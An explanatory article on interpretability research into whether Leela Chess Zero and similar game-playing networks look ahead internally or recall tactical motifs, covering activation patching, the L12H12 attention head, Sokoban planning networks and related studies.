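# Do chess and Go networks search ahead or recall tactical patterns?

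## How a chess or Go network picks a move without a search program

The strongest chess and Go programs rely on search. They try out moves, replies and further replies on an internal board, judge the resulting positions, and play the move that comes out best. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and used a neural network to judge positions. Many programs have since copied this design. The network also plays well without search. Given one position, a good chess network often puts its highest probability on a sacrifice whose purpose becomes clear only a move or two later.

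Since 2024, researchers have been trying to find out how a chess or Go network picks a move without a search program, mostly by examining the internals of Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The network may work through future moves inside its own layers, or it may match the position against tactical patterns it learned in training.

### The network and the search around it

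In an engine of this type, a policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates the chances of a win, a draw or a loss. In Leela the two are a single network until the last stage, where a "policy head" and a "value head" compute these outputs from the same internal numbers.

The program that normally runs around them is Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the current position, the root, and grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For every move in the tree it stores the policy network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe Leela's version. Each pass begins at the root and follows, at every position, the move with the highest

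Q + c · P · √(total visits to the position's moves) / (1 + N)

where c is a number that grows slowly as visits accumulate. When the path leaves the tree, the network evaluates the new position once. Its policy output supplies the P for each move there, and its value estimate travels back up the path, changing sign at every turn because what is good for White is bad for Black. Once the budget runs out, the engine plays the root move with the most visits.

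For example, if c is 2 and the root has 100 visits, the second term gives a capture with a probability of 60% and 90 visits a bonus of about 0.13. A sacrifice with a probability of 5% and no visits gets a bonus of 1.0, which is large on a scale where values run from −1 to 1. The search will soon try the sacrifice, and if the positions that follow turn out well, it will visit the move many more times. A search can therefore choose a good move even when the policy network gives it too low a probability.

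Search also produces the training data. Leela's developers train the policy network to match the share of visits that a search gave to each legal move, and the value network to predict how the game ended. The policy network learns to predict, in a single forward pass (one run on one position), how a search would distribute several hundred evaluations. This training is not quite suited to playing without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that visit counts are only a noisy stand-in for the best move, and that games played with search reach different positions from games played without it.

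Without a search program, a chess or Go network can pick a move in two ways. The simpler is to play the move the policy network ranks highest, which takes one forward pass. The other is to try each legal move, run the value network on every resulting position and choose the best, which takes about twenty passes. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared the two in a recent Leela network with 191 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It reached 2374 Elo by policy and 2466 by value. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to scoring about 64% against the opponent, so the extra passes give a modest improvement. But the value method uses an outside program to step one move ahead, so researchers studying look-ahead inside the network use the policy output, where any look-ahead has to happen within the single forward pass.

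### The Leela network that most studies examine

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied T82-768x15x24h, the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when they began. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann and colleagues later studied the same network. As its name indicates, it uses 768 numbers for each board square and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues count about 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues about 95 million, but the difference doesn't affect any of the papers' arguments.

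The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, or word fragment. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps a list of 768 numbers for it. At the start, this list encodes the piece on the square, some facts about the whole position such as castling rights, and the other squares that a piece of any type could reach from there. The 15 layers then revise all 64 lists together.

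At the end, the policy head derives two new lists of numbers from each square, one for the square as a source (where a move starts) and one for it as a target (where the piece lands). To score a rook move from d4 to h4, it multiplies the source list of d4 by the target list of h4, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the move's logit, a raw score. The program then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities. Because a move's logit depends on the final contents of only two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represents *future* moves anywhere, the squares of those moves are a good place to look.

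The released network takes in the seven previous positions of the game as well as the current one. Artificially altered positions have no history, which makes them hard to use in experiments, so Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the earlier positions. They found this version as strong as the original. Cruz uses it, whereas Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original and give it the real game each puzzle came from.

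Jenner and colleagues put Leela's rating without search at over 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site, because a bot using a slightly smaller Leela network reached that level in blitz and rapid games. Sandmann and colleagues tested the network itself and got lower ratings. It rated 2268 in a tournament against versions of itself that answer from an earlier layer, with one other Leela policy network of known rating included to fix the scale. As a Lichess bot that played only other bots, it rated 2306 in the fastest games, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because each is relative to a pool of opponents. Miłosz and colleagues note that one searchless DeepMind agent rates 2895 in Lichess blitz but 2299 in an engine tournament, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. Jenner and colleagues seem right that the network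 without search is clearly weaker than the best human players but far stronger than most amateurs. With search, Leela competes with Stockfish, a more traditional engine, to be the strongest in the world.

### Convolutional networks, in Go and in older Leela versions

The best-studied Go networks are built differently, as convolutional networks, in which each layer updates a square from the squares next to it. Information moves one square per layer, so it needs seven layers to cross a chessboard and eighteen to cross a full-size Go board, unless the designers add a shortcut. Leela Chess Zero began as an adaptation of one of these Go programs, Leela Zero, and used a convolutional network at first, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) blames this design for the older Leela networks' trouble with ideas that involve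 distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

A transformer removes the limit. Its attention operation is global, as Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, explain, so any square can draw on any other within a single layer. The gain in strength looks considerable. Monroe and colleagues had the 191-million-parameter transformer and a convolutional Leela network of 195 million parameters each play from one forward pass. The transformer came out at 2374 Elo against 2096, and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles against 82.1%. (The two networks had different training histories, so the design need not account for the whole gap.)

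The transformer is also easier to study because it computes an explicit table of which squares take information from which others. A convolutional network has no such table.

### Tools for looking inside

The lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer make up the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an adjustment to each square's list and adds it to the existing values, and Leela then rescales the total. Information that an early layer adds to h4's list can therefore still be there several layers later. Researchers can inspect or alter any square's list after any layer.

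*Attention heads* carry information between squares. For each square, a head computes 64 weights that add up to 1, one for every square on the board, and brings over a blend of those squares' contents in proportion to the weights. Each head therefore has a 64-by-64 table of 4,096 weights for a given position. With 24 heads in each of 15 layers, the network has 360 heads and about 1.5 million such weights. Researchers name a head by layer and number, so L12H12 is head 12 in layer 12. A large weight from g6 to h4 in its table means that the head is copying information from h4 to g6. After the attention heads, a feed-forward step in each layer reworks every square's list separately.

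Jenner and colleagues use *activation patching* to find out which internal values matter. They run the network on a puzzle and record the probability of the correct move. They then run it on a "corrupted" copy of the position, which differs in one detail, such as a missing pawn. Finally, they run the original puzzle again but replace one internal value, say the list for h4 after layer 10, with the corresponding value from the corrupted run. If the probability of the correct move collapses, that list held information about the altered detail that the output depended on. The change to the position has to be small, because a drastic one would disturb nearly everything inside the network and the test would provide little evidence about look-ahead in particular.

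*Ablation* is a blunter method in which the researcher sets a value to zero and observes what the network can no longer do. It needs no second position, but it removes everything the value carried, including whatever a second position would have in common with the first. Zeroing a single attention weight cuts one path between two squares and leaves the others intact.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal values, such as the square on which a piece will land two turns later. High accuracy means that the information is present and fairly easy to extract, but researchers need patching or ablation to test whether the network uses it. The probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so Jenner and colleagues train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline.

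Papers usually report patching and ablation results as a *log-odds reduction*. The odds of a move with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Lowering the log-odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, so the move's probability falls to 0.153 / 1.153, about 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to about 58%, and one from 5% to under 1%. Equal log-odds reductions can therefore be very different losses in percentage points.

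### Counting moves

Chess players count a turn by White and the reply by Black as one move, and call a single turn a ply. Jenner and colleagues call every single turn a move, so the 3rd move of a line is the first player's second turn. "Mate in two" keeps its usual meaning of two turns by the winning side, or three turns in all.

The best line of play for both sides from a given position is its *principal variation*. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, it starts with White's only winning move, a knight sacrifice on g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first and second moves both land on g6, and the third lands on h4.

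When the network receives the starting position, it only has to assign probabilities to White's possible next moves, so the rook move isn't part of its answer. Yet in puzzles like this one, Jenner and colleagues could read the 3rd move from the network's internal values, and Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the result. The dispute is over whether the network works through the line to reach that move, or recognises a familiar combination and recalls the rest along with it.

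## What would count as search, and what as recalled patterns

The dispute began in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where Erik Jenner and colleagues had presented their findings. A user called p.b. suspected that Leela had simply learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. Jenner, who led the study, replied in the comments, and the two resumed the argument later that year. They disagreed about terminology almost as much as about the network, so it helps to compare their accounts using one position, the knight sacrifice on g6.

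### Two ways to find the knight sacrifice

The knight moves to g6, checking the king on h8. A pawn must capture the knight, which opens the h-file, and the rook mates on h4. The king can't escape to g8 because another white piece covers that square.

p.b. described how a network might come to play the knight move without working through any of this. Early in training it learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This rule sometimes recommends a sacrifice that fails. If Black has a bishop on d2, it can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. If Black has a knight on g2, it guards h4 and can capture the rook there. Training corrects these mistakes as they come up, and the rule gains one exception after another until it is reliable. The result is a *recalled motif*, a learned multi-move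 tactical pattern that the network recognises from features of the present position.

A look-ahead procedure would not need either exception built in. It would take the moves that the network already predicts, work out the position after each one, and evaluate the position at the end of the line. With the rook on h4, a general check for blocks and captures would find the bishop's move to h6 or the knight's capture, and the procedure would rate the sacrifice lower. The same check would work for a bishop on c1, or for a mate on the other side of the board.

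Whether the network searches ahead or recalls patterns, it needs information about whether the rook can safely use h4. p.b. therefore argued that destroying this information would make the network do worse either way, and that such experiments can't distinguish the two accounts even in principle. In p.b.'s view, the accounts differ over how the information got there.

This seems right about the bare fact that h4 matters, but too strong as a claim about all such experiments. Researchers can also look at which parts of the network handle the information. If the same part links a future move to the present one in many unrelated combinations, separately learned patterns become a less natural explanation. Jenner replied roughly this way, pointing to attention heads that seem to serve a broad range of positions. p.b. agreed that Leela has general circuits for some jobs, such as working out whether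 a bishop on d2 can reach h6. A pattern-recogniser could use those too. Any chess network needs to know how the pieces move, so shared parts are evidence for look-ahead only if they connect one move to another.

### Look-ahead without search

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that his group would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network. They settled for a much broader idea, *look-ahead*, in which the network represents moves it is likely to make a little later, along at least one line of play, and uses them to choose its present move.

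This definition leaves open how the network gets the information. If the network recalls "the rook mates on h4" when it recognises the pattern, and its choice of the knight move depends on that, then the network meets the definition. p.b. meant something narrower, a general algorithm that goes through the positions a line would produce and assesses them. Separating the two senses removes some of the disagreement, because Jenner could be right that Leela uses future moves and p.b. could also be right that it doesn't work them out by a general method.

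*Search* also requires the network to compare several possible lines and pick among them by how they turn out. Jenner gave an example of a network that looks ahead without searching. It follows one promising line, finds that it ends badly, and falls back on a move that is generally safe. He strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but his group's experiments couldn't show this because they used puzzles with a single clearly best line. He also expected any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, perhaps with no explicit representation of winning as a goal.

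Jenner described to Filan an informal check on whether the network compares alternative lines. In a few puzzles with two different ways to start a mating attack, the group interfered with one of the starting moves inside the network, and the network's evaluation stayed high. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. This result fits a search that keeps the better of two lines, but it also fits a network with two recalled motifs, each enough on its own to signal a win. The group never turned the check into a systematic experiment.

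Even a network that calculates lines of play could do so in more than one way. It might start from the mate that a rook on h4 would give if the h-file were open, then look for a move that opens it. Or it might start from the knight move and work out what follows. Jenner said his group's evidence doesn't distinguish between these options.

### Is there a boundary?

p.b.'s main test was generality. A network that plays lines out can deal with a defence it has never met, whereas a pattern-recogniser has to see many versions of a pattern before it gets the details right. Jenner replied that generality comes in degrees. Suppose the training games include a rook mate on h4 that Black prevents with a bishop move to h6. The network might learn that fact for those squares alone and go wrong when the rook mates on h3. It might learn it for the whole h-file, or for all rook mates, or for mates by bishops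 as well. It might even apply the lesson to a rook that traps a queen. Each of these networks is a little more general than the last, and Jenner saw no point at which pattern recognition stops and look-ahead begins. In the later exchange he described the whole range as running from a literal look-up table to a brute-force tree search with no heuristics at all, with Leela far from both ends.

p.b. answered that the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary. It needs only a stretch of the range that is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the experimental results. That seems a fair answer, and the continuum by itself doesn't meet it. To show that Leela lies outside that stretch, researchers would have to measure how far its handling of one pattern carries over to others.

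But p.b. also said that breadth has nothing to do with look-ahead, which is harder to accept. A network that learned about blocked mates from a few examples and then handled them all correctly would have the main benefit p.b. wanted from look-ahead, the ability to cope with unseen cases. A person calculating goes through the positions in order, but the network might not need to. p.b. relied heavily on the contrast between human calculation, which takes effort and goes step by step, and the way strong players see many combinations at a glance. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game. A single forward pass has no obvious equivalent of effort, so the analogy gives researchers little to test.

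p.b. also proposed a test based on storage. A pattern-recogniser improves by storing more, while a search algorithm needs much less knowledge. Somewhere in training, then, a network that discovers an algorithm should start to discard stored patterns, as small networks do on some toy problems. p.b. thought that Leela never reaches this turning point. Jenner doubted that there is a single such point, but he too expected most of Leela's parameters to hold knowledge and patterns. So they didn't really disagree about Leela here. A network could also spend most of its parameters on patterns and still have a small look-ahead procedure that decides the hard cases.

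p.b.'s last mark of look-ahead was certainty. When every reply is forced, playing the line out to mate proves that it wins, even if nobody has seen the combination before. A recalled motif gives only a strong expectation, because it might not account for some exception.

### Erasing a motif

p.b. offered a thought experiment to make the difference concrete. Imagine training a network to do two things in any position: choose the best move, and predict whether there is a forced checkmate. Now take one tactical motif, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, and remove it from the training data for mate prediction only. The network still learns to play the sacrifice. Will it also predict the mate?

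p.b. argues that a pattern-recogniser would fail because it would never have learned to connect this pattern with mate, while a look-ahead network would succeed because it could follow the moves it already predicts and assess the final position. The result could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but p.b. expected a very low figure.

Jenner expected the mate prediction to carry over correctly for a narrow motif, but he was much less sure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank. He also thought success was more likely if the two outputs were simple final stages on top of a shared network, as they are in Leela.

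This last point weakens the experiment as a test. The shared part of the network may learn a feature that means roughly "the sacrifice works", because move prediction needs it. If that feature is also active in many positions where the mate labels remain, the mate output could learn to use it and get the erased cases right without look-ahead. Failure would also be hard to interpret, since a network might use look-ahead to choose its move without passing the result to the mate output.

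An earlier example of p.b.'s avoids much of this problem. In it, no piece in the training set ever blocks the rook's mate on h4. The network has learned how bishops move and has seen blocked checks elsewhere, but neither output has been trained on this exception. The test is whether the network still plays the sacrifice when a black bishop on d2 can block the mate. Avoiding the sacrifice would show that the network can combine things it has learned separately, but not that it plays the line out. The experiment would require a new network and control over its training games, which p.b. acknowledged as an obstacle to any clean answer.

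### How many lines there are

p.b. had another argument for the difference, that deep combinations are so numerous that practically every one is new. The size of the problem depends heavily on how forced the moves are. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. If both sides may play any of them, the number of lines multiplies by 35 with each single turn. If Black has only one legal reply each time, only White's turns multiply: two turns in a line of 3 moves, three in a line of 5 and four in a line of 7. The count shrinks again if White considers only three forcing moves, such as checks, at each turn.

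| Length of line | 35 choices for both sides | 35 for White, one reply | 3 for White, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 42,875 | 1,225 | 9 |
| 5 moves | about 52.5 million | 42,875 | 27 |
| 7 moves | about 64 billion | about 1.5 million | 81 |

No network could examine billions of lines in a single forward pass, but one might examine 9 or 27, and following the knight sacrifice alone involves just three moves. The number of lines therefore doesn't rule out look-ahead inside Leela if the network first narrows the choice to a few forcing moves.

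The table also doesn't show how many patterns a network that relied on recall would need. Most of the pieces on the board have no bearing on the knight sacrifice, so one motif covers an enormous number of positions. Its exceptions are also limited, because a black knight can guard h4 from only three squares besides g6 (f3, f5 and g2). A network could therefore plausibly handle 3-move lines with a stock of motifs and their exceptions.

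Longer lines are harder to store. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has stored 1,000 motifs of 3 moves each. Two motifs with an opponent's reply between them make a 7-move line, and there are a million ways to pair them. If only one pair in a hundred fits together, that still leaves 10,000 combinations, each with exceptions that depend on how the two motifs interact. A network that could apply its motifs one after another would not have to store these combinations. Longer lines therefore make it easier to tell search from recall, though even there a network may find the right first move by recognising the first motif, without working out the rest of the line.

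### What repetition can mean in a fixed network

A procedure is *depth-extendable* if repeating the same steps lets it handle longer lines without the network having to learn those lines separately. An ordinary search program is depth-extendable because it can run its loop again. Leela's 15 layers each have their own weights, and a forward pass uses each layer once. If layer 9 has learned to work out the reply to a move, layer 10 can't reuse that ability, so training has to produce another copy there. Such a network can be depth-extendable only up to a limit, and only if several layers have learned versions of the same step, each starting from the previous layer's result.

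Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a small network that fits this description. They trained a 6-layer transformer on 150,000 randomly generated trees of 16 nodes, each leading to at most two others. The input listed a tree's connections in shuffled order, along with the starting node (the root) and an end point as the goal. The network had to give the path from the root to the goal, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had never seen.

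Its first layer copies the name of each parent node onto the entry for its child. The network then starts from the goal, and in each later layer an attention head finds the parent of the node it has reached, so the network can climb up to five connections. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

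For paths longer than five connections, the network also runs the same climb from other nodes at the same time, stores the partial paths in parts of the input that hold nothing useful, and joins them. When Brinkmann and colleagues altered the stored paths, the network's predictions didn't change for paths of up to four connections, barely changed at five, and changed substantially beyond that. If these methods fail, the network favours nodes that lead to other nodes over dead ends.

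A transformer with a fixed number of layers can learn a real algorithm but fall back on a rule of thumb when the algorithm needs more layers than the network has. If Leela had something similar, longer lines should take more layers to resolve, and its accuracy should fall once the layers run out. The comparison is limited because every node in a tree has a single parent, so climbing the tree never involves a choice, and the network doesn't need search in the sense of comparing alternatives. In chess, many different moves may lead to the same mating position, and an opponent is trying to prevent it.

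Long procedures of this kind may also be hard to learn in training. Another commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post noted that the gains from adding layers to a searchless DeepMind chess network seemed to level off at about eight layers, and suggested that look-ahead may be hard to learn when layers share no weights and each step has to be learned separately.

### Sokoban networks that improve with extra time

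A recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, doesn't have this problem, and researchers can test the effect of giving it more computing steps. The clearest cases come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, called DRC, applies its three layers three times for every step the player takes. It receives no model of the game's rules and learns only from rewards.

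In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network that plans must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and trained probes to read from it, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter and the direction in which a box would next leave. Together, these readings traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched the player's later moves more closely.

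Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the network's internal values to mark the long route as the plan. When they changed the third layer, the player took the longer path in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% when they added random values of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the plans guide behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests on examples in which the network plans a blocked route and then replaces it. The researchers thought the process looked like a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several routes in parallel.

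Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network and were more cautious about the word "search", which they reserved for a process that generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the one with the highest value. They could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%. But they found no representation of each plan's value and no sign of several plans held at once, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

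There was also a limit to the levels the network could solve. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could play on larger grids, and it solved some levels several times the size of those in training. But in simple, long zig-zag levels, it succeeded on every grid up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 on, however much time it had. Even a network that can repeat its steps freely may have a limit, so a limit in Leela wouldn't by itself count against the idea that it uses a general procedure.

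*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, partly explains how a network could revise plans without comparing their values. It found that the network stores future moves in particular parts of its internal state and extends the planned route square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. At obstacles the network places negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. Whether it counts as search depends on whether search requires comparing routes or only requires that the better one survives, so some of the dispute over the word may remain even once the mechanism is well understood.

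### Arithmetic from many small rules

At the other end, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68 with a large collection of simple rules rather than an algorithm. In one of them, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, are enough for most of its arithmetic performance. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to an even first number or some other simple property of the inputs. No single rule gives the answer, but their combined contributions usually give 158 the highest score.

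The team assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. They switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on questions where that rule applied, and by less on other questions. We would expect this if each rule helps a little and several overlap. The team chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so some categories may reflect human ideas of what a rule should be.

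Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the arithmetic models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. A chess network could also fall between the two. It might have one rule that favours knight checks on a cornered king, another for files that are about to open, and a third for a rook that can reach such a file safely. Together, these rules could give the knight move to g6 a high score in a position unlike any in training. Success in an unfamiliar position would then show that the network generalises, but not that it played the line out. The rules would also fail in a characteristic way. When the arithmetic models answered wrongly, they had enough relevant rules, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

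### What to expect from Leela

Leela may well combine search and recalled patterns. Jenner guessed in his interview with Filan that Leela does some look-ahead in every position, but that it often makes no difference because simpler heuristics already give the right move. If so, a test on ordinary positions could miss look-ahead that matters in difficult ones. The predictions below assume that a network relies mostly on one method, and each prediction could fail.

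If Leela plays the knight move because it has found the mate by looking ahead, its estimate of White's chances should also rise sharply. p.b. later used composed chess problems to check this. But how well the move and the evaluation agree depends on how training connects the two outputs, and the policy output could draw on look-ahead that the value output doesn't use.

| What to check | If Leela has a general look-ahead procedure | If Leela recalls motifs |
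|---|---|---|
| Sharing of mechanism across motifs | The same components connect future moves to the present one in unrelated combinations. | Components for piece movement recur, but those that connect the moves vary with the motif. |
| Reach | Longer forced lines take more layers, and accuracy drops at a similar length for different motifs. | Accuracy depends mainly on how common the pattern was in training, so a long familiar line can be easier than a short rare one. |
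| Comparison of lines | Following one line doesn't require it. If Leela also searches, damage to the best line should shift its choice to the next best. | Several motifs may each support a move, but the network doesn't weigh how their lines end. |
| Agreement of move and evaluation | When Leela finds the knight move, its estimate of White's winning chances should jump. | Leela may choose the knight move while its estimate still follows general features such as material. |
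| Unfamiliar positions | A bishop that can drop back to h6 puts Leela off the sacrifice even if that defence never occurred in training. | Leela keeps playing the sacrifice until training has covered that defence or a similar one. |

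## Interventions on three-move lines in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for components that connect future moves to the present one. They used thousands of positions like the knight sacrifice, where the first move makes sense only because of the third. How they chose these positions heavily affects what the experiments can show.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The group started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, whose software collects them from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage of the side to play. Lichess also supplies each puzzle's principal variation, and the group used only puzzles where it had at least three moves.

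A network can solve many of these puzzles by pattern matching. For example, a knight fork has a recognisable shape, and a network can learn to favour it without considering what comes next. Early experiments on the full set gave noisy results, which Jenner attributed to such puzzles. The group therefore used a much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, to select harder ones. It is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the main network. Each selected puzzle had to meet three conditions.

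| Whose moves | Which network | Probability required | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's | Little Demon 2 | At most 10% on each | Remove puzzles that simple patterns solve |
| The solver's | Leela | At least 50% on each | Ensure that the researchers know which line to look for |
| The opponent's first reply | Little Demon 2 | At least 50% | Leave one likely continuation |

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions. Most of the others failed the first condition. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and found 23,601 puzzles.

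Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and didn't tune them to the later results. However, they decided to use a weak network only after getting noisy results, and doing so immediately made the results cleaner. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes describe positions where the mechanism is easiest to see.

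The filter also can't guarantee that the remaining puzzles need look-ahead. Leela has 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so it can store rarer motifs and more of their exceptions. Even if Leela only recalled motifs, we would still expect it to solve many puzzles that Little Demon 2 doesn't.

### Alterations that the weak network overlooks

Activation patching needs a second version of each position, and the weak network, Little Demon 2, helped choose that too. The group first used another random puzzle as the second position, but this made many parts of Leela seem important. They got much more useful results from small, handmade changes that affected the best move for a non-obvious reason, and they used Little Demon 2 to automate this.

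For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered positions. Each had a single change: a pawn added to an empty square, a pawn removed, or another piece moved to an empty square. The program discarded illegal positions and kept an alteration only if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2. From a starting point of 10%, this allows a drop to about 8%. A larger drop usually meant that the alteration spoiled the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.
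- Leela's estimate of the solver's chances could not rise much, because such a rise often meant that the alteration had created a better move, such as capturing a queen for free.

From what was left, the program took the alteration that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the knight sacrifice, the altered square was h6. The mate only works if h6 is empty, so the alteration must have put something there that blocks the rook's check. This resembles p.b.'s example, in which a black bishop drops back to h6. The change would not affect a crude rule that favours knight checks near a cornered king, but it would affect a network that plays the line out, or one that has learned the motif along with its exceptions. The choice of alterations therefore helps to rule out shallow rules, but it is consistent with both main accounts, lookahead and pattern recall.

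### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In the knight sacrifice, the square that matters most in early layers is h6, the altered square. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate, and in late layers it is g6, where the knight lands.

The group expected the first and last of these, because the two positions initially differ only on h6, and at the end the network scores the knight move from the contents of the squares the knight moves from and to. But nothing in the network's design gives h4 a special role.

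The same pattern held on average across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88. Patching the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the two target squares, lowered them by an average of 0.55. These drops would take a correct move from a probability of 50% to 13% and about 37%, respectively. The comparison is demanding because the 3rd move's target square was fixed in advance, while the other square was the most damaging of 61.

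The effects varied a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that when there was an effect it tended to be large, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10%, but that some puzzles showed no effect. The group examined some of these by hand and thought it could explain them away. Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers, and called the inconsistency one of the big reasons for scepticism.

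A recalled-motif account can easily explain this result because, as p.b. argued, recognising a pattern also requires information about whether the rook can use h4. The account doesn't require that information to be stored at h4, since attention would let g6 read the contents of h6 directly. But the network has plenty of general mechanisms for working out what can reach or attack a square. If those mechanisms store their results on that square, h4 will matter however the network came to connect it with the knight move.

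### One attention weight out of 4,096

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn to find what carries the information from h4 to the squares of the knight move. One head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Vasil Georgiev, a member of the group, had first noticed this head and guessed that it copies information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st.

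The head's attention weights support his guess. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight that moves information from the 3rd target square to the 1st is the largest of the head's 4,096. If the largest weight fell at random, this would happen in about 1 puzzle in 4,000.

The group then set this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in Leela, to zero and changed nothing else in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would take a move from 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

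The timing also fits, because patching the 3rd move's target square has its large effect in layers 10 and 11, while the 1st move's target square dominates from layer 12 onwards. Sandmann and colleagues later tracked the knight sacrifice by applying Leela's policy head to the values after each layer. The sacrifice was already the top choice after layer 9, with a probability of about 15%, before L12H12 could have contributed. Its probability rose from 35% after layer 11 to 53% after layer 12, but that rise also reflects everything else layer 12 does.

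The 10% figure is the upper end of the range, and the damage was smaller in most puzzles. The group thinks other heads may carry similar information, in which case removing one path would leave the others intact.

This result is harder to explain if Leela is recalling motifs. If it had learned each combination separately, we wouldn't expect information about the follow-up move in so many of them to pass through the same weight in the same head. L12H12 also connects one move to another, which general knowledge of how the pieces move does not do.

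But a head can deliver information without having worked it out. For L12H12 to read from h4, something must already have marked h4 as the square that matters for a knight landing on g6. The head's weights come partly from comparing the two squares' lists and partly from an extra term that Leela computes from the whole board. Jenner and colleagues found that the comparison alone is enough to pick out the right square, but they didn't establish how the matching information got onto the two squares. They also didn't study how the network computes the extra term. Leela might recall a tactical motif in earlier layers and then use L12H12 as a general mechanism for passing on the result.

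### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one. Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the consequences of future moves. They inspected attention weights in random positions and found many heads in which each square reads mostly from the squares that one type of piece could reach. They counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Together these make up more than a fifth of all heads and are spread fairly evenly through the network. The evidence for heads tied to other pieces was weaker. The group left out queens because they seem to rely on the rook and bishop heads, and pawns because they move and capture in different ways.

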